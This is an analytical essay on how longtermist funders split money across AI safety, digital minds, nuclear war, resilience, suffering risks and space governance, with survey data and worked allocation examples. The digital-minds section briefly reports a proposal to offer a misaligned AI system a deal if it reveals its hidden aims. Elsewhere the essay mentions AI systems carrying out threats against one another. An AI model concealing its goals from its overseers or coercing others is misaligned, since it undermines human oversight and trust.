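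Rethink Priorities, a research group that works on several causes, lost support for its studies of wild animals and farmed invertebrates. It thought the change had also cost it significant funding for digital minds, though it called this estimate speculative. McCaleb's Navigation Fund agreed to support its insect work through 2026. The group found some new money for digital minds but no long-term commitments. In a later appeal, it set a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and still listed AI and digital minds among its research areas.

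The Navigation Fund did more for animals. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half of Wild Animal Initiative's budget and 80% to 90% of the Shrimp Welfare Project's funding, and the Navigation Fund promised to replace both through 2026. The Shrimp Welfare Project's existing grant lasted until the end of 2025, so the promise gave it about one extra year of funding. Insect welfare researchers had replaced only some of their lost funding.

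The animal groups therefore found one large replacement for Good Ventures, at least temporarily, while the longtermist groups had to combine many smaller gifts. Those gifts kept Lightcone open, but its head had to spend much of his time raising money.

### How far did the limits on political grants go?

Habryka said Open Philanthropy was very hesitant to fund anything that looked right-wing in the United States. Another participant in the forum thread called this false but gave no evidence. Others mentioned earlier grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, for immigration policy and, in 2021, to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had been willing to work with conservatives on some subjects.

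Coefficient Giving says that Good Ventures declined to support some conservative groups working on AI. This is better evidence of a limit on AI policy funding after June 2024 than these grants, which are inconclusive, but it does not show that Good Ventures excluded every such group.

The reason for the limit is also unclear. One reader saw nothing wrong with a liberal donor refusing to support ideas he thought were bad, but would have been more troubled if the donor turned down good projects to keep his influence with Democrats. Moskovitz's public comments do not rule out either motive. He did object to the rationality community's habit of welcoming people with fringe views if they were right about something else, but that objection was more about particular people and their opinions than about party politics.

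The limit probably hurt AI policy more after January 2025, when Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress and conservative groups had better access to the people in power. The SFF could fund some of those groups. Longview called US policy advocacy in general an underfunded priority and supported it in 2025.

### Why fund research on digital minds?

Some longtermists expect most of the minds that ever exist to be digital. Software is easy to copy, and if it can have experiences, decisions about how to build and treat it could affect far more beings than have ever lived. Others have a more immediate worry about the advanced systems that AI safety researchers are trying to control. Habryka thought it would be a serious moral failure not to ask whether those systems matter in their own right.

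The research might also make AI safer. One reader of Berger's post proposed offering a misaligned AI system something it wanted if it revealed its real aims and cooperated. To make such a deal, people would have to know whether AI systems have preferences and what those preferences are. Another reader objected that the system would suspect a trick, since its developers could manipulate its beliefs more easily than they could convince it that the offer was honest.

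Ozzie, a forum user, doubted that the subject was urgent. Ozzie claimed that little or no AI suffering would happen before AI reached human-level general ability, that decisions made soon afterwards would not be permanent, and that much better AI would by then help people answer the question. The reader who had proposed the deals replied that the first claim was only about 75% likely to be true, and that people might have to decide quickly, with vast numbers of digital minds already running.

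Another reader compared the problem to factory farming, which would have been much easier to prevent than it is to end now that billions of people eat its products. The comparison is relevant to the most important disagreement, which is whether early choices last. Suppose a million times as many digital minds exist in later centuries as in the next few decades. A project with a one in a thousand chance of securing good treatment for all the later minds would help 1,000 times as many, on average, as a project certain to help every early one. But nobody can reliably estimate the actual chance, and the advantage disappears if later generations will settle the question afresh whatever people do now.

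The same disagreement affects decisions about which projects to fund. Longview runs a Digital Sentience Fund, whose manager wants the long-run future to go well if humans keep control of AI. A critic feared that the fund would recruit people to study whether today's systems are conscious and how to improve their welfare, and that few of these recruits would consider which minds might one day fill the universe. He thought recruiting them had almost no value. Another participant answered that society will eventually make a political decision about digital minds, and that a research community needs to earn trust before then. This seems a good reason to support some work on present systems, though not every study of them will necessarily affect later decisions.

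### How much money did digital minds receive?

Before 2024, Open Philanthropy had no separate programme for digital minds, though its broad grants to the Future of Humanity Institute may have paid for some work on the subject. Staff were interested in making digital minds a focus area. When Good Ventures declined, Berger asked other donors to get in touch. Moskovitz hoped someone else would pay for the research and take part in the public debate about it. He understood that the field did not yet need much money.

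Longview became the most visible funder of work on digital minds. Its Digital Sentience Fund is private and reports directly to donors, so outsiders cannot add up the grants. Longview directed roughly $15 million to causes outside AI safety in 2025, so its grants for digital minds must have totaled less than that, unless some were counted as AI safety.

It is also unclear how much of Macroscopic Ventures' money went to work on the welfare of AI systems. Work on digital minds may therefore have received a few million dollars a year or considerably more.

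### The partial return of October 2025

Good Ventures changed its position after less than 16 months. On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that it was open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Staff had not yet decided which programme should handle the grants or whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and a few smaller areas, such as broad research on humanity's future.

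Berger did not explain the change. He did not think it would make a huge difference, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects even when Good Ventures was not interested.

The statement did not mention rationality groups, human genetic engineering or the animal causes. Lightcone wrote in its next fundraising appeal that political or institutional constraints still kept many of its former funders from supporting it.

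## Why did nuclear war, resilience, suffering risks and space governance receive little?

In 2025 Open Philanthropy's website listed four areas under global catastrophic risks: AI, biosecurity, forecasting and capacity-building. Nuclear war, resilience, suffering risks and space governance had no programme of their own, so they depended on one-off grants and on other donors. The totals below are rough estimates.

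| Cause | Main recipients | Longtermist money, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Rutgers University; research, dialogue and training projects that Longview supports | $20M–$40M |
| Resilience | Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Probably under $1M in a typical year |
| Suffering risks | Center on Long-Term Risk; some of Macroscopic's grantees | Unknown, but at most about $30M from Macroscopic in 2025 |
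| Space governance | One or more FTX grantees | Under $1M found |

### Nuclear war and the other donors

A nuclear war could kill billions of people, but some would very probably survive, so the longtermist case for preventing one depends largely on what the survivors would do. According to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), Carl Robichaud of Longview argues that such a war would make other technologies more dangerous. Frightened governments might build surveillance states, rush to rely on AI or turn to biological weapons.

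In 2014 Berger thought nuclear weapons had about as much potential for extreme harm as the three risks on his shortlist. He left them off because other philanthropists already funded work on them. Besides nuclear weapons and climate change, he knew of no catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions of dollars a year.

Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, a review from about 2015, shows how "crowded" the field was. Foundations gave around $30 million a year, about two-thirds of it from the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation. Governments spent far more. The US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile asked for $12.6 billion for 2016, including $1.9 billion for non-proliferation. But governments paid for little of what foundations supported, such as policy research, advocacy and unofficial talks between rival states.

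Experts told the reviewers that a new donor could do little for US–Russian arms reductions, because relations were too tense, or for policy on South Asia, which many universities and think tanks already studied. The reviewers found gaps in advocacy in the United States and in policy research based in other countries, such as Pakistan. The research gap was larger, but a US funder without local staff would have struggled to choose and monitor the grants.

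The Hewlett Foundation, which had given about $4 million a year, was already winding down its programme, and the Sloan Foundation, which had given $2.9 million, had left the field.

The field also had at least one great success. Many people think Carnegie and MacArthur grants played a major part in the passage of the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which led to the dismantling of 7,514 nuclear warheads, about 15% of all American and Russian warheads when the act passed.

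None of this moved nuclear war up the list. In early 2015 it was in neither of Open Philanthropy's top two groups of priorities.

### Paying for models of nuclear winter

Open Philanthropy did fund research on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Some scholars had argued that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons could threaten up to a billion people with starvation. The 2015 reviewers thought this estimate was too high because China had grain reserves that would last for months, people could eat crops that normally feed livestock, and higher prices would encourage farmers to grow more. They also noticed that little research had gone beyond crop losses to study how people would cope.

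Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling* describes a three-year grant of $2.98 million, made in March 2017, to model nuclear war and its consequences. Alan Robock of Rutgers and Owen Brian Toon of the University of Colorado Boulder planned to study which wars were plausible, how much would burn, where the soot would go and how the climate would respond. They would then estimate the effects on farming, the oceans, the economy and food supplies. Open Philanthropy's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* records another $3 million over three years.

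These grants come to about $1 million a year for six years. They could change estimates of how bad a nuclear war would be, but they were not meant to make one less likely. Claire Zabel, who ran the field-building programme, investigated the second grant, which suggests that Open Philanthropy had no nuclear specialist to do it.

### The MacArthur Foundation withdraws

MacArthur gave the field about $100 million between 2015 and 2020, or $17 million a year, compared with roughly $10 million in 2014. This was part of a "big bet", a large programme with a time limit. A review found that the programme would not reach its ambitious goals in time, according to MacArthur's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. The foundation decided to stop at the end of 2020, but planned to make a final $30 million of grants first, according to MacArthur's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*.

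Toma put private funding for nuclear issues at about $47 million a year, including $15 million from MacArthur. She expected the total to fall only to $42 million after 2023, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. That plan relied on the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed before MacArthur's money ran out. Without that $10 million, Toma's forecast becomes $32 million, a fall of about a third instead of a tenth.

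She predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", since several organisations had few large donors besides MacArthur. Early evidence is less bleak. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers ten "anchor" organisations that shared $12.8 million of the final grants. Nearly half had found at least some replacement money, though most of the ten worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in another part of the programme said women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly for lack of funding.

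The evaluators finished their interviews in July 2024, too soon after the last grants to rule out a larger loss of expertise. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that grantees thought nuclear security faced the most acute problems of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

### Longview and Founders Pledge respond

Longview hired Robichaud from the Carnegie Corporation, where he had managed nuclear grants. He already knew the field when Open Philanthropy's reviewers interviewed him in 2014, well before longtermists took much interest in it. But after FTX collapsed, his programme had only about $500,000 to give away in 2023.

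The programme had recovered somewhat by 2025. Longview Philanthropy helped launch a $10 million consortium of nuclear funders that year and organised a summit for wealthy donors. It entered 2026 with four nuclear grantmakers, compared with six for AI. Its *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* lists three kinds of work: policy proposals that officials can use when an opportunity arises, unofficial talks between major powers, and training for technical experts who might join a government.

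Even if the consortium spent its $10 million in a single year, that would be less than MacArthur used to give annually. It is also unclear how much of the money was Longview's.

Founders Pledge mainly contributed research and advice. Its *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* warns donors that the probability of nuclear war, its consequences and the best ways to prevent it are all very uncertain. The organization's researchers recommended work on what happens after the first weapon goes off, such as crisis hotlines that might stop a war from spreading, because other donors had neglected this work. They thought the field could use much more money. Founders Pledge's Patient Philanthropy Fund also helped pay for Toma's report.

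The upper end of the $20 million to $40 million estimate for nuclear work is based on a total of about $36 million, made up of $6 million for Rutgers, all of FTX's $15 million award to Longview, and the roughly $15 million that Longview directed outside AI safety in 2025. Much of the FTX and Longview money was for other causes, and some of the FTX money may never have arrived. But the total also leaves out grants from Founders Pledge and from Longview in other years. The estimate amounts to 1% to 2% of the roughly $1.9 billion that longtermists gave over the period.

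Small donors may soon hear more about nuclear risk. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that both funds the organization relied on for catastrophic risks were closing. Of the eight possible replacements it approached, only Longview's nuclear fund was ready for evaluation. Even if that fund does well, Giving What We Can does not expect to give it the whole balance, because its donors differ on how to reduce catastrophic risk.

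### Why the gap drew so little longtermist money

MacArthur's exit from nuclear funding was badly timed. It decided to leave when longtermist money was becoming plentiful, but its grants ended after FTX had failed and Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar. Open Philanthropy's call for applications from FTX's grantees also excluded nuclear work.

The gap also raised the value of a nuclear grant less than one might expect. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a field's funding, as Open Philanthropy usually assumes, a fall from $47 million to $32 million makes the next dollar worth 47% more. If nuclear grants had been a third as valuable as AI grants before MacArthur left, they would still have been only about half as valuable afterwards.

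Some of MacArthur's old grantees were also a poor fit for longtermist donors. In 2014 the foundation concentrated on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists, and some of its last grants were for diversity in the field and the safe expansion of nuclear power. Longtermists usually care more about preventing a war between major powers. Toma advised new donors not to simply take over MacArthur's list of grantees.

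MacArthur's disappointment with its own programme may have discouraged other funders. That would be a poor reason to avoid the field, because failing to meet an ambitious target by a deadline is weak evidence of whether other work could make war less likely.

Crowding was no longer a convincing reason either. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $351 million to AI safety, security and field-building, 11 times the $32 million in the adjusted forecast for the whole nuclear field. According to Giving What We Can's page on Longview's fund, only about 0.005% of philanthropy goes to nuclear risk.

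Longtermists' doubts that nuclear war would cause extinction explain more of the low funding. In *Nuclear safety/security*, Rockwell (2023) asked why effective altruists did not give nuclear risk higher priority. One forum user, Nathan Young, replied that he thought a nuclear war was very unlikely to kill everyone. He put the chance that even 1,000 to 10,000 survivors would eventually rebuild at 60% to 90%. Matt Lerner of Founders Pledge answered that the evidence for this was thin and that such a small population might well die out. He accepted that there were good arguments for ranking other risks higher, but thought some nuclear grants could still be highly effective.

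An invented example shows why this matters so much to a longtermist. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century, and a 1% chance that such a war would leave only a few thousand survivors. If those survivors had a 25% chance of failing to rebuild, the middle of Young's range, the chance of permanent disaster would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 0.025%. Snyder-Beattie's estimate for a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival is 1% to 3%, at least 40 times higher.

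The ranking can reverse for someone who counts only people now alive. If the war would kill half of humanity, a 10% chance of war means 400 million expected deaths, five times as many as a 1% chance of extinction.

Others who replied to Rockwell doubted that donors could do much. Jackson Wagner, who said he was no expert, guessed that the biggest obstacle was access. AI researchers went to some of the same parties as effective altruists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but he knew nobody at US Strategic Command or in China's rocket force. It was also hard to tell which policies would help. For example, scrapping American land-based missiles would shrink the arsenal, but an enemy might then redirect warheads from missile silos to cities.

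Founders Pledge's staff disagreed that there was little left to fund. They work on the subject and advise donors about it, so they know the opportunities better than most forum users, but they also have some incentive to find them.

### Resilience

If prevention fails, preparation could determine how many people survive and whether civilisation recovers. The same food plan could help after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact, because each could block sunlight. Open Philanthropy was interested in such projects in early 2015, but after a brief look at food security it found no consensus on which ones were promising.

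ALLFED studies how to feed people after a catastrophe of this kind. David Denkenberger, one of its founders, told Rockwell's readers that preparing for nuclear winter was about as cost-effective as work on AI safety, and so was preparing for a long loss of electricity, which high-altitude nuclear explosions could cause. He cited Monte Carlo analyses, which repeat a calculation many times with different values for each uncertain quantity. This method shows how uncertain the answer is, but it can't correct a badly chosen range of values.

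His argument relies more on neglect than on the size of the risk, and he agreed that AI safety should receive more money in total. Suppose AI safety receives $350 million a year and resilience $1 million. By Open Philanthropy's rule for the value of an extra dollar, a dollar for resilience does as much good as a dollar for AI safety if resilience is 1/350 as important. But if resilience funding rose to $10 million a year, resilience would have to be 1/35 as important. The rule is also unreliable for a tiny field, where there may be only one or two groups to fund.

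It is also uncertain how much preparation would help. Open Philanthropy's reviewers expected fewer deaths because people would adapt, for example by eating livestock feed and planting more land, but people would do these things without a plan. ALLFED's work is most valuable if the disaster is too severe or sudden for ordinary adaptation, and only if governments follow its advice.

Denkenberger and Young also disagreed about how dangerous it would be for humanity to shrink to a few thousand people. Denkenberger thought the population might take 100,000 years to recover, and that a supervolcano erupts about every 30,000 years. If eruptions are random, the chance of at least one during the recovery is about 96%. But if the population grew by just 0.1% a year, 10,000 people would become eight billion in about 14,000 years. The chance of an eruption in those years would be 36%, and an eruption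 might not kill everyone.

Young replied that survivors could live in a city's supermarkets. He said a city with three days of food for a million people could feed 1,000 people for 30 years. The food would actually last them about eight years, and Denkenberger expected more people to be competing for it.

ALLFED's most visible longtermist funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended only $30,000 for it in 2025. ALLFED had to downsize heavily, and several other catastrophic-risk groups also shrank. The FTX Future Fund may have given more to resilience in 2022, but its accounts combined recovery from catastrophe with biosecurity.

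### Suffering risks

Some futures could contain so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. Preventing extinction does not make these futures less likely, and could make them possible, so people who worry about them want separate work on preventing them. How much they would pay for that work depends on how likely they think such futures are and how much weight they give to suffering compared with happiness.

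The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group, studies how advanced AI might lead to such outcomes, for example through conflicts between AI systems. It has relied largely on donors outside Open Philanthropy's circle. Macroscopic Ventures, which Ruairí Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded, is the largest funder with closely related interests.

Macroscopic's work on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AIs could reduce suffering risks, such as a cruel ruler using AI to stay in power, people mistreating vast numbers of digital minds, or AI systems carrying out threats against one another. But a donor with no special concern about suffering could support all of this work.

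Manifund estimates that Macroscopic gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2025. It is unclear how much of that was mainly for suffering risks, because the only AI programme Macroscopic names is AI governance. If a third was, suffering risks received $10 million, more than the SFF recommended for all causes outside AI that year. If none was, they may have received very little. Macroscopic also funds animal welfare and work on reasoning and democracy.

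Suffering risks may therefore have been the best funded of these four causes in 2025, although tallies by cause would show almost no funding for them. Open Philanthropy published a review of nuclear policy in 2015 but no similar comparison of suffering risks with its other causes, so we can only guess why it did not set up a programme for them.

### Space governance

Most of the resources humanity could ever use are in space. If early rules about who may claim them endure, those rules could affect far more people than any law on Earth. States might also fight over space, or weapons in orbit might make war more likely. The main objection, as with digital minds, is that later generations may ignore or replace whatever people agree now.

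The FTX Future Fund is the only large longtermist funder whose published breakdown has a line for space governance. The amount was under $1 million, all of it from regrantors, and the breakdown does not list the recipients. The fund's staff chose no grants in the area, and none came from its large open call. A lack of suitable projects therefore probably mattered at least as much as a lack of money.

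Even $1 million would be about 0.05% of longtermist giving over the period. Funders may have filed other relevant grants under AI policy or global priorities research, but there is no sign of a programme at any large funder.

### Four explanations compared

The table shows how well each explanation fits each cause.

| Explanation | Nuclear war | Resilience | Suffering risks | Space governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
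| Lower estimate of existential risk | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Few organisations | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| No responsible grant officer | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Differing values | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Weak |

The first explanation fits nuclear war best. Longtermists mostly held back from funding work on it because they expected humanity to survive a nuclear war. Funders agreed that such a war would be a catastrophe, and experienced organisations in the field needed money. MacArthur's final programme alone had 33 grants in its four main parts.

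A lack of organisations is less convincing as a full explanation, because AI safety also lacked them in 2015, and Open Philanthropy spent the next decade helping to build the field. It could have tried to do the same for resilience or space governance if it had thought they were as important.

The history of geoengineering suggests that having a grant officer helps a cause get funding. Berger had ranked geoengineering above AI, but staff hesitated to hire a specialist and it never became a focus area. This explanation overlaps with the others, because the decision not to hire someone partly reflects a judgment about the cause. Having an officer is also not enough. Robichaud, at Longview, had the expertise and a list of organisations in need, but in 2023 he had hardly any money to give them.

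Concentrated funding made each of these obstacles worse. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* argues that FTX's collapse made longtermists even more dependent on Open Philanthropy, and that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. If there had been several large funders, a cause that one of them ranked third or fourth might have been another's first choice.

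Differing values matter most for suffering risks. Two donors who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether additional money should go to preventing extinction or to preventing a future full of suffering. Macroscopic could act on its own values because it had its own money. Supporters of nuclear policy, resilience and space governance mostly had to persuade donors who already preferred something else.

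## Was the money well divided?

A fixed budget does the most good when the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good. If the last dollar given to AI did more good than the last dollar given to biosecurity, a funder could do better by moving money from biosecurity to AI until the last dollar did equal good in both. The best division can still be one in which a single cause receives most of the money, if its grants stay valuable after it has received a lot.

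### A worked example

Open Philanthropy usually assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of a cause's funding adds the same amount of good. Each cause has a weight *w*, proportional to the good that a doubling does there. If the cause gets *x* dollars, the good it does is *w* × log(*x*), and one more dollar adds *w* ÷ *x*. The total good across causes is greatest when *w* ÷ *x* is the same for every cause, so a cause's best share of the money is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

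Suppose AI has a weight of 6, biosecurity 3 and nuclear risk 1. The best split of a $100 million budget is then $60 million for AI, $30 million for biosecurity and $10 million for nuclear risk. If AI's weight doubles to 12 and the budget rises to $160 million, the best split becomes $120 million, $30 million and $10 million. AI's share rises from 60% to 75%, but the other two causes get as much as before. If the budget had stayed at $100 million, biosecurity would have fallen to about $19 million and nuclear risk to about $6 million.

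A smaller share is weak evidence that funders neglected a cause. Biosecurity's share, for example, fell by more than half between 2017–2019 and 2025, even though its funding rose.

Under this assumption, moderate mistakes waste little money. A funder who splits the original $100 million 80/15/5 instead of 60/30/10 does as much good as one who divides $90 million perfectly. Giving a small cause almost nothing wastes more. A funder who cuts nuclear risk to $1 million and gives AI $66 million and biosecurity $33 million does only as much good as one who divides $87 million perfectly.

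That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because the formula assigns enormous value to the first few dollars given to any cause. In practice, a field with no organisations may need a million dollars before it achieves anything.

Returns may also diminish more slowly than the formula assumes. If ten times the money does twice as much good, as Karnofsky guessed, the split would change from 60/30/10 to about 69/26/5.

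The right split also depends on what other donors give. If someone else already gives biosecurity $20 million, the total is $120 million and the ideal amounts become $72 million, $36 million and $12 million. Biosecurity's share is $36 million, so the funder should give it only $16 million. The formula also leaves out the option of saving money for later and any effect that progress on one cause has on another.

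Few funders have measured how quickly returns diminish. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* shows one way to try. Organisations at the forum, an invitation-only meeting for people who help steer effective altruism, estimated how much extra money they could use in a year before further spending became half as cost-effective. The median answer was $5 million, and the total was $86 million. With logarithmic returns, an organisation reaches that point when its budget doubles, so a funder could compare each answer with the organisation's current budget. But organisations have an obvious reason to overstate how much money they could use.

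### What people said they wanted

Several groups have been asked how effective altruism should divide its resources. The best-known answer is the "ideal portfolio" that 80,000 Hours published in 2021, which averages the views of people at the 2020 EA Coordination Forum. The portfolio gives 28% of all resources to AI, 23% to community-building and research on priorities, 9% to biosecurity, 4% to other catastrophic risks and 9% to "broad longtermist" work, such as improving how institutions make decisions. Most of the rest goes to global health and animals. The author's guesses were similar.

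The table leaves out causes that are not longtermist, as well as community-building and research on priorities where respondents gave separate figures for them. The remaining answers are rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Survey | Respondents | AI | Biosecurity | Other longtermist causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 EA Coordination Forum | Not published | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 Meta Coordination Forum | 41 | 63% | 16% | 21% |
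| 2024 Meta Coordination Forum | 25 | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| Wider community, winter 2023–24 | About 600 | 59% | Included in next column | 41% |

The 2024 row is approximate because it combines answers to two questions. The last row comes from Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, whose respondents allocated 23.2% of all resources to AI and 16.0% to other existential risks.

Biosecurity received about the share these groups wanted, with 16% of the money that Coefficient Giving reported for AI, field-building and biosecurity in 2025. The other longtermist causes received far less than the fifth to a quarter of longtermist resources that people at the three meetings wanted them to have. Nuclear risk and global priorities research each received only about 1% to 2% of the money over the decade, and resilience and space governance received even less. Even if all the community-building and priorities research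 that the 2020 group wanted is counted as part of AI's share, 18% is left for the other causes.

80,000 Hours had noticed part of this gap. It thought broad longtermist work received at most 1% of resources, because Open Philanthropy did not fund it and no other donor seemed to give it more than $1 million a year. Fewer than 100 people worked on it. 80,000 Hours wanted the first grants mainly to test whether any of this work deserved much more support.

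The surveys asked about people's time as well as money, and the two can be divided very differently. In 2019, AI and biosecurity each received about $40 million, but 80,000 Hours estimated that 430 highly engaged effective altruists worked on AI and only 96 on biosecurity. If a year of work is worth $100,000, AI received $83 million in money and labour and biosecurity $51 million. That value for a year's work could be wrong by a factor of ten, but AI clearly received more labour.

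#### How much weight the answers deserve

Many respondents depended on the funder whose choices they were, in effect, judging. An earlier survey, for the 2019 EA Leaders Forum, drew 33 replies from 56 invitations. More than half of the replies came from six people at Open Philanthropy and 12 at four organisations it funded: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. On average, respondents wanted 54% of resources to go to long-term causes and 24% to near-term ones. Some forum users complained that the survey had missed many groups working on global poverty and animals.

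In 2023, respondents rated how much their organisation's priorities ended up deferring to Open Philanthropy, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The average was 4.4, compared with 2.1 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. Berger and Zabel, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, were also invited that year. If respondents approve of Open Philanthropy's split, they may partly be repeating the funder's own views. Their wish for more spending on other causes is more informative, because it goes against what the funder did.

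The wider community's answers are more independent, since few of the 600 respondents can have relied on Open Philanthropy for their income. They gave AI about the same share of longtermist resources as the leaders at the meetings did. But many of them had probably read the same writers as the leaders, so the agreement only modestly supports the leaders' judgment.

Respondents also disagreed more than the averages suggest. In 2024, Rethink Priorities found that individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to 45% of all resources. If half of a group wants 90% for one cause and the other half wants 10%, the average is 50%, which nobody in the group wants. 80,000 Hours itself thought it more important to compare specific opportunities with the funding bar than to aim for particular percentages.

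### The case for concentrating on AI

People who favour concentration think AI's weight is much larger than any other cause's. In Snyder-Beattie's example, the risk from AI is 10 to 30 times the biological risk. If a doubling of funding would remove the same fraction of each risk, AI should get 91% to 97% of the money for the two causes. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving gave AI too little in 2025. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the fractions are equal. If a doubling removes five times as large a fraction of the biological risk, AI's best share falls to between 67% and 86%.

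The case for prioritizing AI safety is stronger if transformative AI arrives within a few years, because an AI safety grant that comes a decade late may then be worthless, while work on asteroids or space law could resume later. Moskovitz made a similar point in 2024, when he said AI safety seemed to deserve more of his and Tuna's attention "in this period of time". He hoped this would not always be true.

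But urgency can also be a reason to spend faster on all causes. Respondents in 2024 thought effective altruists should spend about 12% of their current financial resources each year for the next five years. A fund that earned a 5% return and kept spending that amount each year would run out in about 11 years. Spending faster could give AI much more money without cuts to other causes, but it would leave less for future projects.

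Concentrating money on fewer causes also saves effort. Staff who know one field well can judge its grants faster, and a tiny programme may need almost as much of a manager's attention as a large one. This matters most when a funder is short of staff, as Open Philanthropy often was.

### The case for spreading the money

Uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to spread money than it first appears. Suppose AI's weight in the worked example is equally likely to be 1 or 11. The average is still 6, so a funder maximising expected good should still split the money 60/30/10.

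However, many people reject that way of choosing. In the 2022 part of their survey, Elsey and Moss found that 37% of respondents endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if that made having no impact more likely, while 41% disagreed. Someone who dislikes the risk of achieving nothing has reason to back several causes.

Even a risk-neutral funder should worry about biased estimates. If staff make rough guesses about the value of 20 causes and pick the highest, they are likely to have overestimated the winner. They can correct for this by moving every guess towards the average, and the least certain guesses furthest. The correction could be large for a cause like AI, which has little history to learn from.

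There may also be an important cause that nobody has examined properly. In 2019, respondents gave an average chance of 43% that some neglected cause deserved over 20% of effective altruism's resources. In 2023, the average was 26%, but the median was only 10%, and many respondents thought the question was badly defined. Three respondents suggested digital sentience. Small grants can help a funder find such a cause, and keep a few experts in a field that might later need many more.

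Several independent donors are less likely than one to miss a good cause. If each of five donors has a 20% chance of missing it, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If they all rely on the same advisers and forecasts, that chance could be close to 20%. Longtermist funders were probably closer to the second case, since they shared evaluators, grantees and friends.

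These arguments support modest, steady funding for more causes much better than they support a large move away from AI. Five per cent of the $416 million that Coefficient Giving reported for AI, field-building and biosecurity in 2025 is about $21 million, which is at least half of what longtermists gave to reduce nuclear risk in the whole decade. Taking all of it from AI and field-building would have lowered their share from 84% to 79%. The money would have done less good only if the best unfunded projects in every other cause were worse than the last few AI grants, and the published evidence does not show whether they were.

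### The dangers of one dominant donor

According to 80,000 Hours, no other donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared for several years before 2021. FTX briefly became one. Some smaller funds also relied on Good Ventures' money. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that about half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money came from Open Philanthropy.

When one donor supplies most of the money, a fall in the donor's wealth or a change of mind affects many organisations at once, as the 2024 exits showed. Grantees may also avoid subjects or opinions they expect the donor to dislike. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had unintentionally caused some of this and said he would try to reduce it. Other people may copy the donor's priorities too. One forum user had met several people who treated Open Philanthropy's budget as a conclusion about which causes mattered most,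 when it also reflected what two donors were willing to fund.

Berger himself called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He thought more donors would make the field more stable by adding money and reducing the demands on Good Ventures' time.

Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how centralised funding had become, and cited its refusal to support his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. He said Open Philanthropy took six months to answer his last request, then told him it would fund only his work on LessWrong, without asking what the other projects would cost. He stopped working on Lightspeed largely for this reason. He had heard much of the earlier discouragement in casual conversations with staff and people close to them, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

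One reader replied that Jaan Tallinn was already paying for these projects and was their natural funder. The reader added that if Open Philanthropy had paid too, the projects would have looked more like regranting programmes than independent funders. Habryka answered that he had wanted money for software and staff, not for grants, but conceded that it was not crazy to leave the funding to Tallinn. His complaint is stronger as a criticism of Open Philanthropy's priorities than as evidence that it tried to block rivals.

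Others also blamed senior effective altruists, saying they had been content with two large funders and had discouraged people from taking well-paid jobs to fund donations. One commenter regretted having given that advice. Another pointed out that sales and marketing might make up 20% to 60% of a growing business's costs, whereas funders usually gave charities just enough to do their work, leaving them little to spend on finding new donors.

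One advantage of a dominant donor is that it can block a project that might harm the whole field. When there are many possible funders, such a project can go ahead if only one of them misjudges it. A participant in the same discussion gave FTX's rapid grants as an example, and doubted that the movement could have both more donors and better control over its reputation. But a dominant donor can also block good projects.

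Habryka and Moskovitz also disagreed about whether new donors should join Open Philanthropy. Habryka thought that anyone bringing more than about $200 million should set up a separate organisation and hire some of Open Philanthropy's staff, because those who stayed would keep worrying about Moskovitz's reputation. Moskovitz hoped that other donors would make Open Philanthropy itself more independent of him, and offered to leave its board. Starting separately would make a new donor less likely to repeat the same mistakes, but the donor would have to build a team instead of getting experienced advisers immediately.
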